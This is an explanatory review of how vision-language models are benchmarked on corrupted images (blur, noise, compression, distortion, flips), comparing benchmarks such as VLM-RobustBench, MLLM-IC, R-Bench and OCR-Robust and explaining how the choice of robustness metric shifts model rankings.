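# Which tasks and which multimodal models lose most when images are corrupted

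## How multimodal models are tested on corrupted images

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a receipt and ask what the total was, and the model writes an answer. Research papers call these models VLMs, LVLMs, MLLMs or LMMs, but the differences rarely matter. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models are proprietary, so users can access them only through the maker's service. The Qwen-VL and InternVL families are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters.

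Most published accuracy figures for multimodal models come from sharp, well-lit images, but everyday photographs are often blurred or poorly lit. A corruption is a change to an image, such as blur, sensor noise, fog, compression or a change of resolution, that no attacker has optimised. To measure its effect, researchers compare a model's clean accuracy (the share of questions it answers correctly on the unaltered images) with its accuracy on corrupted copies. The difference, in percentage points, is the drop. Since 2023, researchers have run a series of experiments to find out which abilities show the largest drops, and in which models.

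### From pixels to an answer

Most multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called the connector or projector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. *IQA-T1* (2026), a paper on grading image quality with multimodal models, writes the first two steps as z = M(E(I)), where I is the image, E is the encoder, M is the connector, and z is a list of L vectors with d numbers in each. These vectors are the image tokens. The language model chooses each token of its answer based on z, the question, and the tokens it has already written.

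Preprocessing resizes the photograph to dimensions that the model accepts and divides it into a grid of patches, and the encoder computes a vector for each patch. The number of vectors, or image tokens, that reach the language model varies widely between models. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares seven open-weight models. LLaVA-1.5-7B passes on the vectors for all 576 of its patches. InternVL3.5-8B starts with 1,024 and merges them into 256 tokens, while Mistral Small 3.1 ends up with 81. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder and uses a single linear projection to send 280 image tokens to the language model.

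Tests corrupt the image before the model preprocesses it. *RECAP* (2026), for example, adds noise or compression to the pixels at this stage. When preprocessing then resizes the image, it can reduce the damage or make it worse. Shrinking a noisy photograph averages neighbouring pixels and removes some of the noise, but shrinking a slightly blurred page of small print may make the letters unreadable.

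Corrupting an image changes the vectors that the encoder produces, but not in proportion to the damage. *IQA-T1* reports that a photograph and a noisy copy of it often yield nearly identical vectors, even when people would rate their quality very differently. This is a problem for a model that grades image quality, but it helps a model that names what is in the picture, provided that the encoder has discarded the noise and kept the object. Corruptions that move pixels around may be harder for the encoder to handle. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) hypothesize in *VLM-RobustBench* that warping the contents of a patch takes the encoder further from what it learned in training than changing the brightness does.

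Bhutani and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on a clean photograph but wrongly on a blurred, noisy or dark copy. They ran the model on the degraded copy, overwrote some image tokens partway through with the values those tokens had for the clean photograph, and checked whether the right answer came back. In four models with a vision encoder, overwriting the 12 to 23 tokens with the highest estimated influence on the answer restored half as many correct answers as overwriting all the image tokens. Choosing tokens in random order took four to fifteen times as many to get the same result. The damage that changes an answer is therefore concentrated in a few tokens, probably those covering whatever the question is about.

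Past a certain layer of the language model, even replacing all the image tokens with clean ones seldom corrects the answer, because the language model has already moved the image information it needed to the positions of the question's words. This layer differs from model to model. The team used synthetic corruption and tuned it to lower each model's score by about 15 percentage points, so the results may not apply to milder or natural corruption.

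A correct answer on a badly corrupted image is weak evidence that the model made anything out. Models can sometimes answer without the image, using the wording of the question and general knowledge, which researchers call language priors. For example, a model asked the colour of a badly blurred banana can guess yellow and will probably be right. Bhutani and colleagues found that some answers stayed correct even when they replaced the image's tokens at the first layer with those of a plain grey picture. On multiple-choice questions, a blind guess is also right one time in four with four options and one time in ten with ten.

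A model may answer a question about a corrupted image wrongly because it never knew the fact in question, rather than because it couldn't see the evidence. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) addresses this by starting with images that the model being tested recognises. It then applies a mixture of blur, noise, JPEG compression and downsampling, increasing the strength one level at a time until the model no longer recognises the image. It counts only the image at that first failing level as a case of missing visual evidence.

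### The corruption experiment

The standard design comes from work on image classifiers, older systems that only assign a label to a picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. ImageNet-C measures average performance under corruptions that are not tailored to the classifier, whereas research on adversarial attacks measures worst-case performance under tiny changes computed to fool one particular network.

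Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, extended the method to models that combine images and text. They used the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C plus speckle noise and a stylising filter, on tasks that included captioning. Most later teams take an existing question set, corrupt its images at several severities, and compare the model's answers on the original and corrupted images.

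Saxena and colleagues test each model in 133 corrupted settings, made up of 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven on-or-off changes such as flipping the image. They also test it on the clean images and with no image at all. The test without images shows how well a model can answer from language priors alone. To limit the work, they sampled a fifth of each question set (869 and 532 questions), but each model still has to produce about 189,000 answers. In the smaller sample, one percentage point is five or six answers, so very small drops deserve little weight.

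Tests usually change only the image between runs. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* that when the question, the answer options and their order are fixed, any shift in the model's answers must come from the image. An early exception is *ChEF* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which also corrupted the question text and switched the answer options around, so its robustness scores mix the effects of image and text changes.

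Captions are tested differently because an image has no single correct description. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, had models describe corrupted images and computed how well each description fitted the clean original. This measures consistency, which is not quite the same as correctness.

Benchmarks define severity differently. *RECAP* uses three JPEG quality settings, 70, 30 and 10, which range from almost invisible damage to obvious blocks. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases its levels on human perception. At the lowest level, people can only just tell the corrupted copy from the original, and at the highest, the damage can lead them to wrong answers, for instance about how many people are in the picture. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues,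 2025) uses five levels. For corruptions without a natural upper limit, its appendix sets the top level at the strongest setting that still leaves the image recognisable to people. Because the highest level may mislead people in one benchmark but should leave the image recognisable in another, performance drops "at high severity" are not comparable between the two.

Results also depend on which questions and corruptions a benchmark includes. Sui and colleagues began with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six sets and kept 849, favouring those on which three small models changed their answers as the corruption grew stronger. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tried 18 corruptions in a pilot and kept five, partly because those five separated the models well. They dropped pixelation, the most damaging, because it made characters unrecognisable and the task nearly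 impossible. Such selection makes differences between models easier to see, but it probably also makes the average loss larger than it would be with ordinary questions and corruptions.

Nearly all of these corruptions are synthetic, because measuring a drop in performance requires a clean version of the same image. Li and colleagues produced some of theirs physically, by taking a good photograph and then retaking it with different lighting, camera settings or surroundings. In an appendix, Qiu, Kan and colleagues report a small check of how well software imitates real motion blur, using a statistical distance between sets of images (lower means more alike). Artificially blurred photographs were 15.9 from really blurred ones, while sharp photographs were 22.9 away. The result is encouraging but covers only one corruption at one severity.

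### The corruption groups

ImageNet-C has four groups of corruptions: noise, blur, weather and digital. Later benchmarks added colour changes, geometric changes and occlusion, and in some of them resolution is a separate group.

| Group | Examples | Cause or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted pane, a moving camera |
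| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, local stretching, an enlarged small image, lossy storage |
| Colour | Hue, saturation, gamma | Colours or tones change while shapes stay in place |
| Geometric | Rotation, shear, perspective | The content turns, slants or tilts |
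| Occlusion | Central, random or grid-shaped masks | Part of the image disappears |
| Resolution | Downsampling, upsampling | Software recomputes the image with fewer or more pixels |

Papers group corruptions differently. ImageNet-C classes the elastic transformation, which stretches and squeezes small regions of an image, as a digital corruption, while Saxena and colleagues class it as geometric and also group brightness and contrast with colour. Li and colleagues sort their 33 corruptions by the stage at which each arises, from the scene and the lens, through encoding and transmission, to final retouching. A finding about "digital corruptions" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the corruptions in that group.

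An image labelled with one corruption can also contain another. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the images labelled Gaussian noise are also slightly compressed. They also asked that nobody train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, so that the test would measure how networks handle corruptions they have not seen. But a multimodal model trained on web images has presumably already seen plenty of blur and compression.

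### Question sets and benchmarks

Five existing datasets supply many of the images and questions in the experiments:

- MMBench: multiple-choice questions on perception and reasoning, from where an object is to how two people are related.
- MMMU-Pro: professional-level questions from 30 subjects across the sciences and humanities, with ten answer options in its standard form.
- TextVQA: questions about writing that appears in photographs, such as signs.
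- GQA: questions about the attributes, categories and relations of objects in a scene.
- COCO captions: everyday photographs with descriptions written by people, a common test of captioning.

Some recent benchmarks cover a single use or a single kind of damage. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) blurs, crops, rotates and fades the images in chemistry and mathematics questions. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues) varies only the resolution, with 14,400 samples across 12 settings. *CLEAR* (2026) introduces MMD-Bench, which uses six established question sets to trace losses to separate abilities. Its appendix criticizes R-Bench for lacking clean counterparts and controlled severities, which seems to conflict with the paired images and three corruption strengths described in the R-Bench paper by Li and colleagues.

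The table lists the main general benchmarks and a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues for reading text. The first version of *VLM-RobustBench* covered 11 open-weight models, and the conference version covers 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini.

| Date | Benchmark | Models | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | ChEF (Shi and colleagues) | 9 | Multiple choice, with the question text corrupted too |
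| January 2024 | MMCBench (Zhang and colleagues) | 39 for images to text | Captions |
| October 2024 | R-Bench (Li and colleagues) | 20 | Multiple choice, short answers, captions |
| October 2025 | MLLM-IC (Qiu, Kan and colleagues) | 11 | Questions sorted into 34 abilities |
| November 2025 | Bench-C (Sui and colleagues) | 13 | Multiple choice from six question sets |
| March 2026 | VLM-RobustBench (Saxena and colleagues) | 11, later 15 | Multiple choice from MMBench and MMMU-Pro |
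| June 2026 | OCR-Robust (Cheng and colleagues) | 18 | Reasoning over text, charts, tables and geometry diagrams |

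## How a loss is measured and why rankings depend on it

Two models can swap places in a robustness ranking without a single answer changing, because researchers compute the loss from corruption in different ways. Most of the formulas combine some of these four accuracies:

- A is clean accuracy.
- C is accuracy on corrupted images.
- N is accuracy with no image at all.
- G is the accuracy that blind guessing would give, for example 25% with four answer options.

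### Drop

The drop, A − C, is the easiest measure to read, since a drop of 5 points means five fewer correct answers per hundred questions. But it doesn't account for the starting accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 80% has the same drop as one that falls from 30% to 20%, although the first has lost a ninth of its correct answers and the second a third.

The drop is also a net figure. Under corruption some answers go from right to wrong, and others go from wrong to right. Saxena and colleagues call these harmful and helpful flips, and count both as shares of all questions:

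drop = harmful flips − helpful flips

When the MMMU-Pro images were flipped vertically, nine models went from right to wrong on an average of 8.3% of the questions and from wrong to right on 4.1%. Accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, although the result changed on about one question in eight. Many of the gains are probably luck, since a model that is guessing may guess differently when the image changes.

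An average over many corruptions can hide a few very large drops, so the same team also reports each model's largest drop and counts how many of the 133 corrupted settings do serious harm. That count depends heavily on the threshold. The team calls a drop of more than 10 points catastrophic and a drop of more than a tenth of clean accuracy a severe failure. Gemma-3-12B scores 33.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, so any drop of more than 3.3 points is a severe failure for this model. It fails severely in 27% of the settings and catastrophically in none.

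### Retention and the OCR-Robust index

Retention is C / A, the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps. Cheng and colleagues compute it for each of the 15 corrupted settings in OCR-Robust (five corruptions at three severities) and report two summaries:

average retention = the mean of C / A over all settings, with each ratio capped at 1

worst-case retention = the lowest C / A in any setting

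The cap stops a lucky gain under one corruption from cancelling a real loss under another. It also means that a model unaffected by corruption will score slightly below 1, because the cap removes random gains but keeps random dips. Worst-case retention shows weaknesses that the average hides, but it depends on how many settings the researchers try. The worst result from 133 settings will usually be lower than the worst from 15, even for the same model, so worst-case figures from different benchmarks are not comparable.

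Cheng and colleagues combine these summaries with clean accuracy (as a fraction) in a Corruption Robustness Index:

index = cube root of (A × average retention × worst-case retention)

The index uses a geometric mean so that a model cannot make up for one very poor component with two good ones. Clean accuracy times worst-case retention is the model's lowest accuracy in any setting, so the index is the cube root of the product of that lowest accuracy and average retention. Average retention varies little between models, so the index mostly ranks them by their lowest accuracy.

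In OCR-Robust, the system with the highest average retention on charts, tables and geometry diagrams also has the lowest index. Of the 18 systems tested, this one is a pipeline in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 transcribes the image and GPT-5.1 answers from the transcript without seeing the picture. Its retention is 0.982 and its index is 0.593, but its clean accuracy is only 26.4%. A transcript loses most of a chart's visual structure, so the questions that the pipeline gets right are probably those with the answer printed in legible text, and mild corruption has little effect on them.

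Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, has the highest clean accuracy on the same questions (78.2%) but an average retention of only 0.892. Under its most harmful corruption, it answers about 49% of questions correctly, compared with 21% for the pipeline, so it is the better choice for actual work despite its lower retention.

### Floor effects and the correction for chance

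Random guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right, so a model with 90% clean accuracy can fall 65 points before it reaches that level, while a model with 35% can fall only 10. This floor effect makes weak models look robust. Retention, the share of clean accuracy a model keeps, doesn't remove it. If both models fell to guessing, the strong one would retain 28% of its accuracy and the weak one 71%.

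Shi and colleagues corrected for this in ChEF by subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies:

chance-corrected retention = (C − G) / (A − G)

A chance-corrected score of 1 means that the model has kept all of its accuracy above guessing, and 0 means that it has kept none. On MMBench, where random choice gives 27.6%, InstructBLIP scored 65.7% on clean images and Kosmos-2 scored 32.8%. If corruption reduced both to guessing, InstructBLIP would drop 38 points and keep 42% of its clean score, while Kosmos-2 would drop only 5 points and keep 84%. Both measures would make Kosmos-2 look more robust, but the corrected score would be 0 for both models.

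The correction fails when a model scores close to chance on clean inputs. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, Kosmos-2 scored 34.6% on clean inputs, while random choice gives 35.8%. The denominator is then negative, and a 5-point drop would produce a "retention" of more than 500%. Even for a model just above chance, the denominator is so small that two or three questions can change its retention a great deal. A model that cannot do the task on clean images has no measurable robustness on it, so it makes sense to leave it out.

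ChEF's published scores can't be traced to any one image corruption. Besides corrupting the question text, Shi and colleagues applied four corruptions in sequence to each image (a noise, a blur, a weather effect and a digital corruption), each at random severity, and then cropped, resized and rotated it.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

Guessing at random is often too low a floor, because language priors can take a model well above chance. Saxena and colleagues use their test without images to define

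visual gain = A − N

relative corruption error = (A − C) / (A − N)

The relative corruption error is the share of the image's benefit that the corruption removes. At 0%, the corrupted image is as useful as the clean one. At 100%, the model would do equally well with no image, and above 100% it would do better without the image. The measure equals 1 minus ChEF's chance-corrected retention, with N in place of G.

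This measure is also less reliable when its denominator is small. Saxena and colleagues call the division well-defined because visual gain exceeds 7 points for every model and question set they tested. That rules out dividing by zero, but not large errors. A drop of 3 points is a relative corruption error of 6% for a model with a visual gain of 48, and 42% for one with a gain of 7.1. A handful of questions can change the second figure much more than the first.

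### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C has its own summary measure, and Saxena and colleagues adapted it. It uses errors instead of correct answers. For each type of corruption they add up a model's error rates (1 − C) over the three severities and divide by the same sum for a reference model:

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates / sum of the reference model's error rates

Mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over all 49 types, and lower is better. Dividing by a reference keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The reference is the model with the lowest clean accuracy, which is Gemma-3-12B on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro. It scores 100% by definition.

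Mean corruption error favours models that are accurate on clean images, because errors on corrupted images include all the errors that a model would have made anyway:

1 − C = (1 − A) + drop

Most corruptions cause small drops, so the clean errors make up most of the total. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B gets 9.3% of the clean questions wrong and Gemma-3-12B gets 14.7% wrong, a ratio of 63.3%. Qwen3-VL-30B's published mean corruption error is 62.9%, so the 133 corrupted settings added almost nothing to what the clean scores already showed. On both question sets, the model with the highest clean accuracy also has the lowest mean corruption error.

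Saxena and colleagues recommend this measure for ranking models by robustness, though they acknowledge that models with high clean accuracy tend to do well on it. It ranks models by how rarely they are wrong on corrupted images, so it is a poor guide to which model loses least unless the models start from similar clean accuracy.

### One pair of models, six comparisons

Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3-VL-4B illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. On clean MMMU-Pro images, the 30B model scores 40.7% with a visual gain of 17.0 points, and the 4B model scores 31.5% with a visual gain of 7.1. The largest drop is 14.5 points for the 30B model and 7.4 for the 4B model. The table applies each measure to these figures. In the chance-corrected row, G is 10% because the questions have ten options.

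| Measure | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-4B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 14.5 points | 7.4 points | 4B |
| Worst-case retention | 64% | 77% | 4B |
| Chance-corrected retention, worst case | 53% | 66% | 4B |
| Relative corruption error, worst case | 85% | 104% | 30B |
| Relative corruption error, mean of 133 settings | 12.1% | −6.8% | 4B |
| Mean corruption error | 89.0% | 98.9% | 30B |

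The larger model loses more points and a larger share of its accuracy, but only the smaller one loses the whole benefit of the image. Subtracting the visual gain from clean accuracy shows that the two do about equally well without images, at 23.7% for the larger model and 24.4% for the smaller. The larger model gains much more from images, so it has more to lose. At its worst it still scores 26.2%, slightly above its accuracy without images, while the smaller model scores 24.1%, slightly below its own. The 4B model's seemingly better retention is mostly a floor effect, since it would retain 77% of its accuracy with no image at all.

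Correcting for chance doesn't help here, because both models score far above 10% without the images. Only a comparison with the blind score shows that the smaller model has no accuracy from the images left to lose.

The 104% figure is imprecise. The drop of 7.4 points exceeds the visual gain of 7.1 by less than two questions out of the 532 in the sample. With that many questions, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about two points, so the visual gain is itself uncertain. If the gain were 9 points, the same drop would give 82%, and the two models' ranking would reverse. The larger model's figure is also in doubt, because Saxena and colleagues give its largest drop as 14.5 in their main summary but 13.9 in their breakdown by corruption. The lower value would make its relative corruption error 82%. The safe reading is that at its worst the smaller model loses roughly all of the image's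 benefit and the larger one loses most of it.

The negative mean for Qwen3-VL-4B needs similar caution. On average, the model scored about half a point higher on corrupted images than on clean ones, and its accuracy rose in 74% of the settings. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model barely uses the images in these questions. That may be right, but half a point is two or three questions, and all 133 comparisons share the same clean score. If that score was slightly low by chance, nearly every corruption will appear to help.

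### Consistency and R-Bench's two scores

For captions, Zhang and colleagues measured self-consistency in MMCBench. They used CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors that researchers can compare, and computed two scores from the similarity (cosine) between vectors:

- The image-to-caption score compares the original image with the caption that the model writes for the corrupted copy.
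- The caption-to-caption score compares the caption for the original image with the caption for the corrupted copy.

They add up the average similarities for 29 corruptions and multiply by 100, so the maximum is 2,900.

Li and colleagues, who built R-Bench, object that similarity between a model's outputs for the clean and the corrupted image does not measure robustness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer for both gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues concede that a model that consistently writes poor captions may still score high when they compare its captions with each other.

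A model's rank can depend on which score is used. CogVLM has the best image-to-caption score of 38 entries but ranks 21st on caption-to-caption similarity. ViT-GPT2, an early captioning model, is second from last on the image-to-caption score. Yet on randomly chosen images with light corruption, its captions are more similar to each other than CogVLM's are (2,169 against 2,119). This may be because a vague caption fits many versions of a picture, while a detailed one includes more that can change.

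The objection is weaker for the image-to-caption score, which Zhang and colleagues use for their main ranking, because a wrong caption should match the original picture poorly however often the model repeats it. But this score doesn't subtract how well the model describes clean images, so it measures the quality of captions under corruption, not the loss. It also penalises a model for declining to answer. MiniGPT-v2 came last because it tended not to caption corrupted images at all, which in some uses would be the better behaviour.

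R-Bench replaces similarity with a pair of scores. Absolute robustness compares the answer on the corrupted image with the correct answer. Relative robustness multiplies two comparisons:

relative robustness = (match between clean answer and correct answer) × (match between clean answer and corrupted answer)

On multiple-choice questions, correctness and stability are each either 0 or 1, so a question counts only if the model answers correctly on the clean image and gives the same answer on the corrupted one. A repeated error now scores 0. For captions and short answers, a language model grades each part between 0 and 1. Multiplying two partial scores gives low results even for stable models. For example, a caption that earns 0.5 on each part gets 0.25.

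On multiple-choice questions, relative robustness equals clean accuracy minus harmful flips, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. Despite its name, it isn't a proportion of clean accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 64% with no helpful flips, and another stays at 60% without changing any answer. The first model scores higher on both of R-Bench's measures, 64% against 60%, although it has lost a fifth of its accuracy and the second has lost none. Li and colleagues average the two scores for their final ranking, which therefore also favours models that are accurate to begin with.

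### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which model gets the most answers right on poor images? | Accuracy on corrupted images, or mean corruption error across many corruption types | Neither isolates the loss |
| How many more mistakes will a system make if its images get worse? | Drop | Weak models have little room to fall |
| Which model keeps the largest share of its ability? | Retention, corrected for chance on multiple-choice questions | Unstable for models near chance |
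| How much of the image's benefit survives? | Relative corruption error | Needs a large visual gain |
| How badly can one corruption hurt? | Largest drop or worst-case retention | Depends on how many settings the researchers tried |
| Which correct answers will change? | Harmful flips | Self-consistency alone rewards repeated errors |

All of these measures except relative corruption error and the self-consistency scores need only the model's answers to clean and corrupted images, so researchers could report several with little extra work. Sui and colleagues instead compute their Bench-C score from the logits, the numbers from which a model computes the probability of each option.

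The choice of measure matters most when testing whether models that rank high on clean images also keep more of their accuracy on corrupted ones. If two models lose the same amount of accuracy, the one with higher clean accuracy does better on mean corruption error, the OCR-Robust index and both R-Bench scores. A correlation between any of these measures and clean accuracy is therefore partly built in, and cannot show that better models are more robust.

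The drop has the opposite bias. Strong models have more points to lose, and a model that was lucky on the clean questions will seem to lose more because it is unlikely to be as lucky on the corrupted ones. Retention reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it, and it still has the second. The fairest test uses many questions that models can't answer without the image, so that the floor is low, the visual gain is large, and a few lucky answers make no difference.

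## Which corruptions do harm, and how visual and reasoning questions differ

Saxena and colleagues built VLM-RobustBench around two question sets that depend on the image to very different degrees. MMBench questions are mostly about things anyone can see in the picture, while MMMU-Pro questions also require subject knowledge and reasoning. They applied the same 49 kinds of corruption to both sets, in 133 settings. The main results are averages over nine open-weight models that had to reply with only a single letter. Each image has a fixed random seed, so every model receives the same noise or missing patch.

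### The most and least harmful corruptions

The table shows average drops on MMBench. Where Saxena and colleagues publish results only by model or model family, the table gives the average of those results.

| Corruption | Setting | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | Sixfold (high) | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion | High | 25.3 |
| Upsampling | Threefold (mid) | 15.7 |
| Zoom blur | High | 11.7 |
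| Solarising | All but the darkest tones inverted (high) | 10.3 |
| Vertical flip | On or off | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion | On or off | 10.1 |
| Pixelation | High | 9.4 |
| Shot noise | High | 8.5 |
| Glass blur | Low | 8.1 |
| Downsampling | To 15% of the original size (high) | 7.4 |
| Horizontal flip | On or off | 6.9 |
| Glass blur | High | 5.7 |
| Darkening | To a tenth of the original brightness (high) | 1.6 |

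The largest single drop, 33.9 points, came from sixfold upsampling in Molmo2-8B. The largest drop from elastic distortion was 28.8 points. Most settings do far less harm. At low severity, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption show a drop of one point or less, and even at high severity a quarter of them do. Threefold upsampling, sixfold upsampling and strong elastic distortion account for 27 of the 58 drops above 10 points. The Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families lose less than a point on average under JPEG compression at quality 20. The same headline figures appear in the conference version by Saxena and colleagues.

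The upsampling result is hard to explain. Enlarging a picture removes no detail, whereas shrinking it to 15% of its size does, yet shrinking lowers the score by only 7.4 points. The published settings list only the scale factors (1.5, 3 and 6) and the word "interpolation", and don't describe what happens to the enlarged image afterwards. One guess is that the software cropped it back to its original dimensions. At sixfold enlargement, that would leave one thirty-sixth of the scene, which could explain a drop of 30 points. Until this is settled, it would be rash to conclude from the top row of the table that ordinary resizing ruins a model's answers.

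The figures for flips and inverted colours probably also overstate the harm, because Saxena and colleagues keep the original answer key even though these changes can alter the right answer. MMBench includes questions about where objects are. If a photograph is turned upside down, a model that correctly places the lamp at the bottom is marked wrong. The same problem arises when a model is asked the colour of a car in a photographic negative. Nobody has worked out how much of the 10-point losses comes from such questions.

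Darkening seems to do little harm, although the exact figure is uncertain. The appendix lists an average drop of 4.0 points for the three Qwen3-VL models, but only about 3.1% of their answers changed from right to wrong, and the drop can't be larger than that share.

### Severity and the case of glass blur

Saxena and colleagues also conclude from the ranking that how bad a corrupted image looks to a person only weakly predicts how much it hurts a model's performance. Their main example is glass blur, which at its lowest severity hurts performance five times as much as darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness.

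Glass blur is an odd example to rely on here, because its harm falls as its severity rises, from 8.1 points at the lowest setting to 5.7 at the highest. In ImageNet-C, glass blur smooths the image, swaps pixels at random with their neighbours, and smooths it again. VLM-RobustBench lists only the strength of the smoothing, which goes from 0.5 to 1.3. If the amount of swapping stays the same, the "low" version contains fully scrambled pixels with little smoothing to hide them, and the "high" version may be the easier picture, which would mean the odd result comes partly from how the settings are labelled.

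Within a single corruption, severity predicts harm fairly well on MMBench. The average relative corruption error (the share of the image's benefit that corruption removes) rises from 1.6% at low severity to 4.0% at mid and 9.7% at high. On MMMU-Pro, the drop shrinks at some point as severity rises in 56% of model-corruption pairs, compared with 30% on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues argue that these reversals reflect real model behaviour because fixed seeds make the corruptions identical in every run. But the results still depend on which 532 questions were sampled. Most drops on MMMU-Pro are a point or less, which is at most about five questions, so many of the reversals could be chance.

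### The patch hypothesis

Saxena and colleagues attribute the fact that distortion and resampling do the most harm to the way vision encoders divide an image into patches. Elastic distortion and glass blur rearrange pixels within and between patches, so the encoder receives patches unlike those it was trained on. Resampling leaves interpolation artefacts that may have a similar effect. Darkening, noise and compression change pixel values but leave edges and shapes in place, so the encoder can still extract roughly the same features.

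The idea is plausible, but the team didn't test it. They recorded the models' answers but didn't measure how far each corruption moves the encoder's vectors, or compare encoders that use patches with those that don't. They show that spatial corruptions turn far more answers from right to wrong, with 29–36% for sixfold upsampling against 1–4% for strong JPEG compression. This mostly restates the drop in accuracy, counted question by question.

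Some of their own results also fit the hypothesis badly. Inverting the colours leaves every edge where it was but still lowers scores by 10.1 points, and solarising lowers them by about as much. Rotating an image by 30 degrees changes the contents of nearly every patch, yet rotation is not among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models on MMBench, at any severity. One could test the hypothesis directly by warping images at scales smaller and larger than a patch and checking whether the damage changes at the patch size.

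### Why MLLM-IC finds blur worst and geometry harmless

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* seems to contradict all this. Its benchmark, MLLM-IC, sorts 40 corruptions into nine groups, and geometric changes do the least harm. On a reduced version of the benchmark, the 11 models tested average 65.0% on clean images. The table shows how much each group of corruptions lowers that average.

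| Corruption group in MLLM-IC | Average accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 55.1% | 9.9 |
| Compression | 56.2% | 8.8 |
| Texture changes | 56.7% | 8.3 |
| Noise | 58.0% | 7.0 |
| Shape changes | 59.3% | 5.7 |
| Occlusion | 61.5% | 3.5 |
| Weather | 61.9% | 3.1 |
| Colour | 63.2% | 1.8 |
| Geometric | 63.9% | 1.1 |

The pattern holds for most of the 11 models. Blur is the most harmful group of corruptions for seven of them, and geometric changes are the least harmful, or tied for least harmful, for ten.

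Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of "geometric". In MLLM-IC, a geometric change applies the same transformation matrix to every pixel, so the whole picture turns or slants together. Corruptions that distort regions of the image separately count as shape changes. VLM-RobustBench classes elastic distortion, which works region by region, as geometric, along with rotation, shear and perspective. Elastic distortion is the only one of these that does great damage. Rotation, shear, perspective and combined rotation and scaling aren't among the five most harmful corruptions for any model on MMBench. So in both benchmarks, turning or slanting the whole picture does little harm, at least at the angles they use.

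The results of VLM-RobustBench and MLLM-IC also roughly agree that local distortion does more harm, but the size of the effect differs. In VLM-RobustBench, elastic distortion lowers the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families by about 11 points, averaged over its three severities, while the shape changes in MLLM-IC lower scores by 5.7 points. MLLM-IC averages over five severities and several corruptions, which may be enough to explain the gap.

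Blur and compression probably rank so high in MLLM-IC because it applies them more severely than VLM-RobustBench does. Definitions can't explain the ranking. The strongest Gaussian blur in VLM-RobustBench has a radius of 2.5 pixels, which is mild for a large photograph, whereas MLLM-IC increases open-ended settings until a person can only just recognise the image. The compression results also suggest that severity matters, since compression is the second most harmful group in MLLM-IC but almost harmless in VLM-RobustBench, where JPEG quality never falls below 20. The age of the models is a less likely reason, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the newer models in MLLM-IC, loses 13.4 points to blur, more than the average.

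Flips remain a point of disagreement between MLLM-IC and VLM-RobustBench. A vertical flip is a single transformation of the whole image, so it is geometric by MLLM-IC's definition, but it lowers scores by 10.3 points in VLM-RobustBench. Part of this drop may come from questions whose correct answer changes with the flip.

The labels vary even within one research group. *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead authors as MLLM-IC, groups shearing and elastic transformation under "geometric distortion", although the group's earlier definitions would separate them. The paper also proposes sorting corruptions by whether they mainly disturb shape or texture, which is more informative than "geometric" because it describes what the model can no longer use.

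Their supplement also covers mixed corruptions, which are common in real photographs. On an object classification test, a LLaVA model scores 49.5% on images with noise and then blur, but 25.1% with blur and then noise, assuming the labels list the corruptions in the order they were applied. A ranking of single corruptions can't predict such effects. Blurring a noisy picture averages out some of the noise, while adding noise to a blurred one covers what little detail is left.

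### Corruptions that models have already seen

Training data may also explain the ranking. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions no longer test how vision models handle unfamiliar images. Blur and noise were new to classifiers trained on ImageNet's clean photographs, but training sets scraped from the web already contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images.

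The paper gives three pieces of evidence. Pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions were easy to find in LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images. Modern models also score similarly well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores vary widely on the paper's own benchmark. Finally, the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower for more similar sets of images, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and the paper's benchmark.

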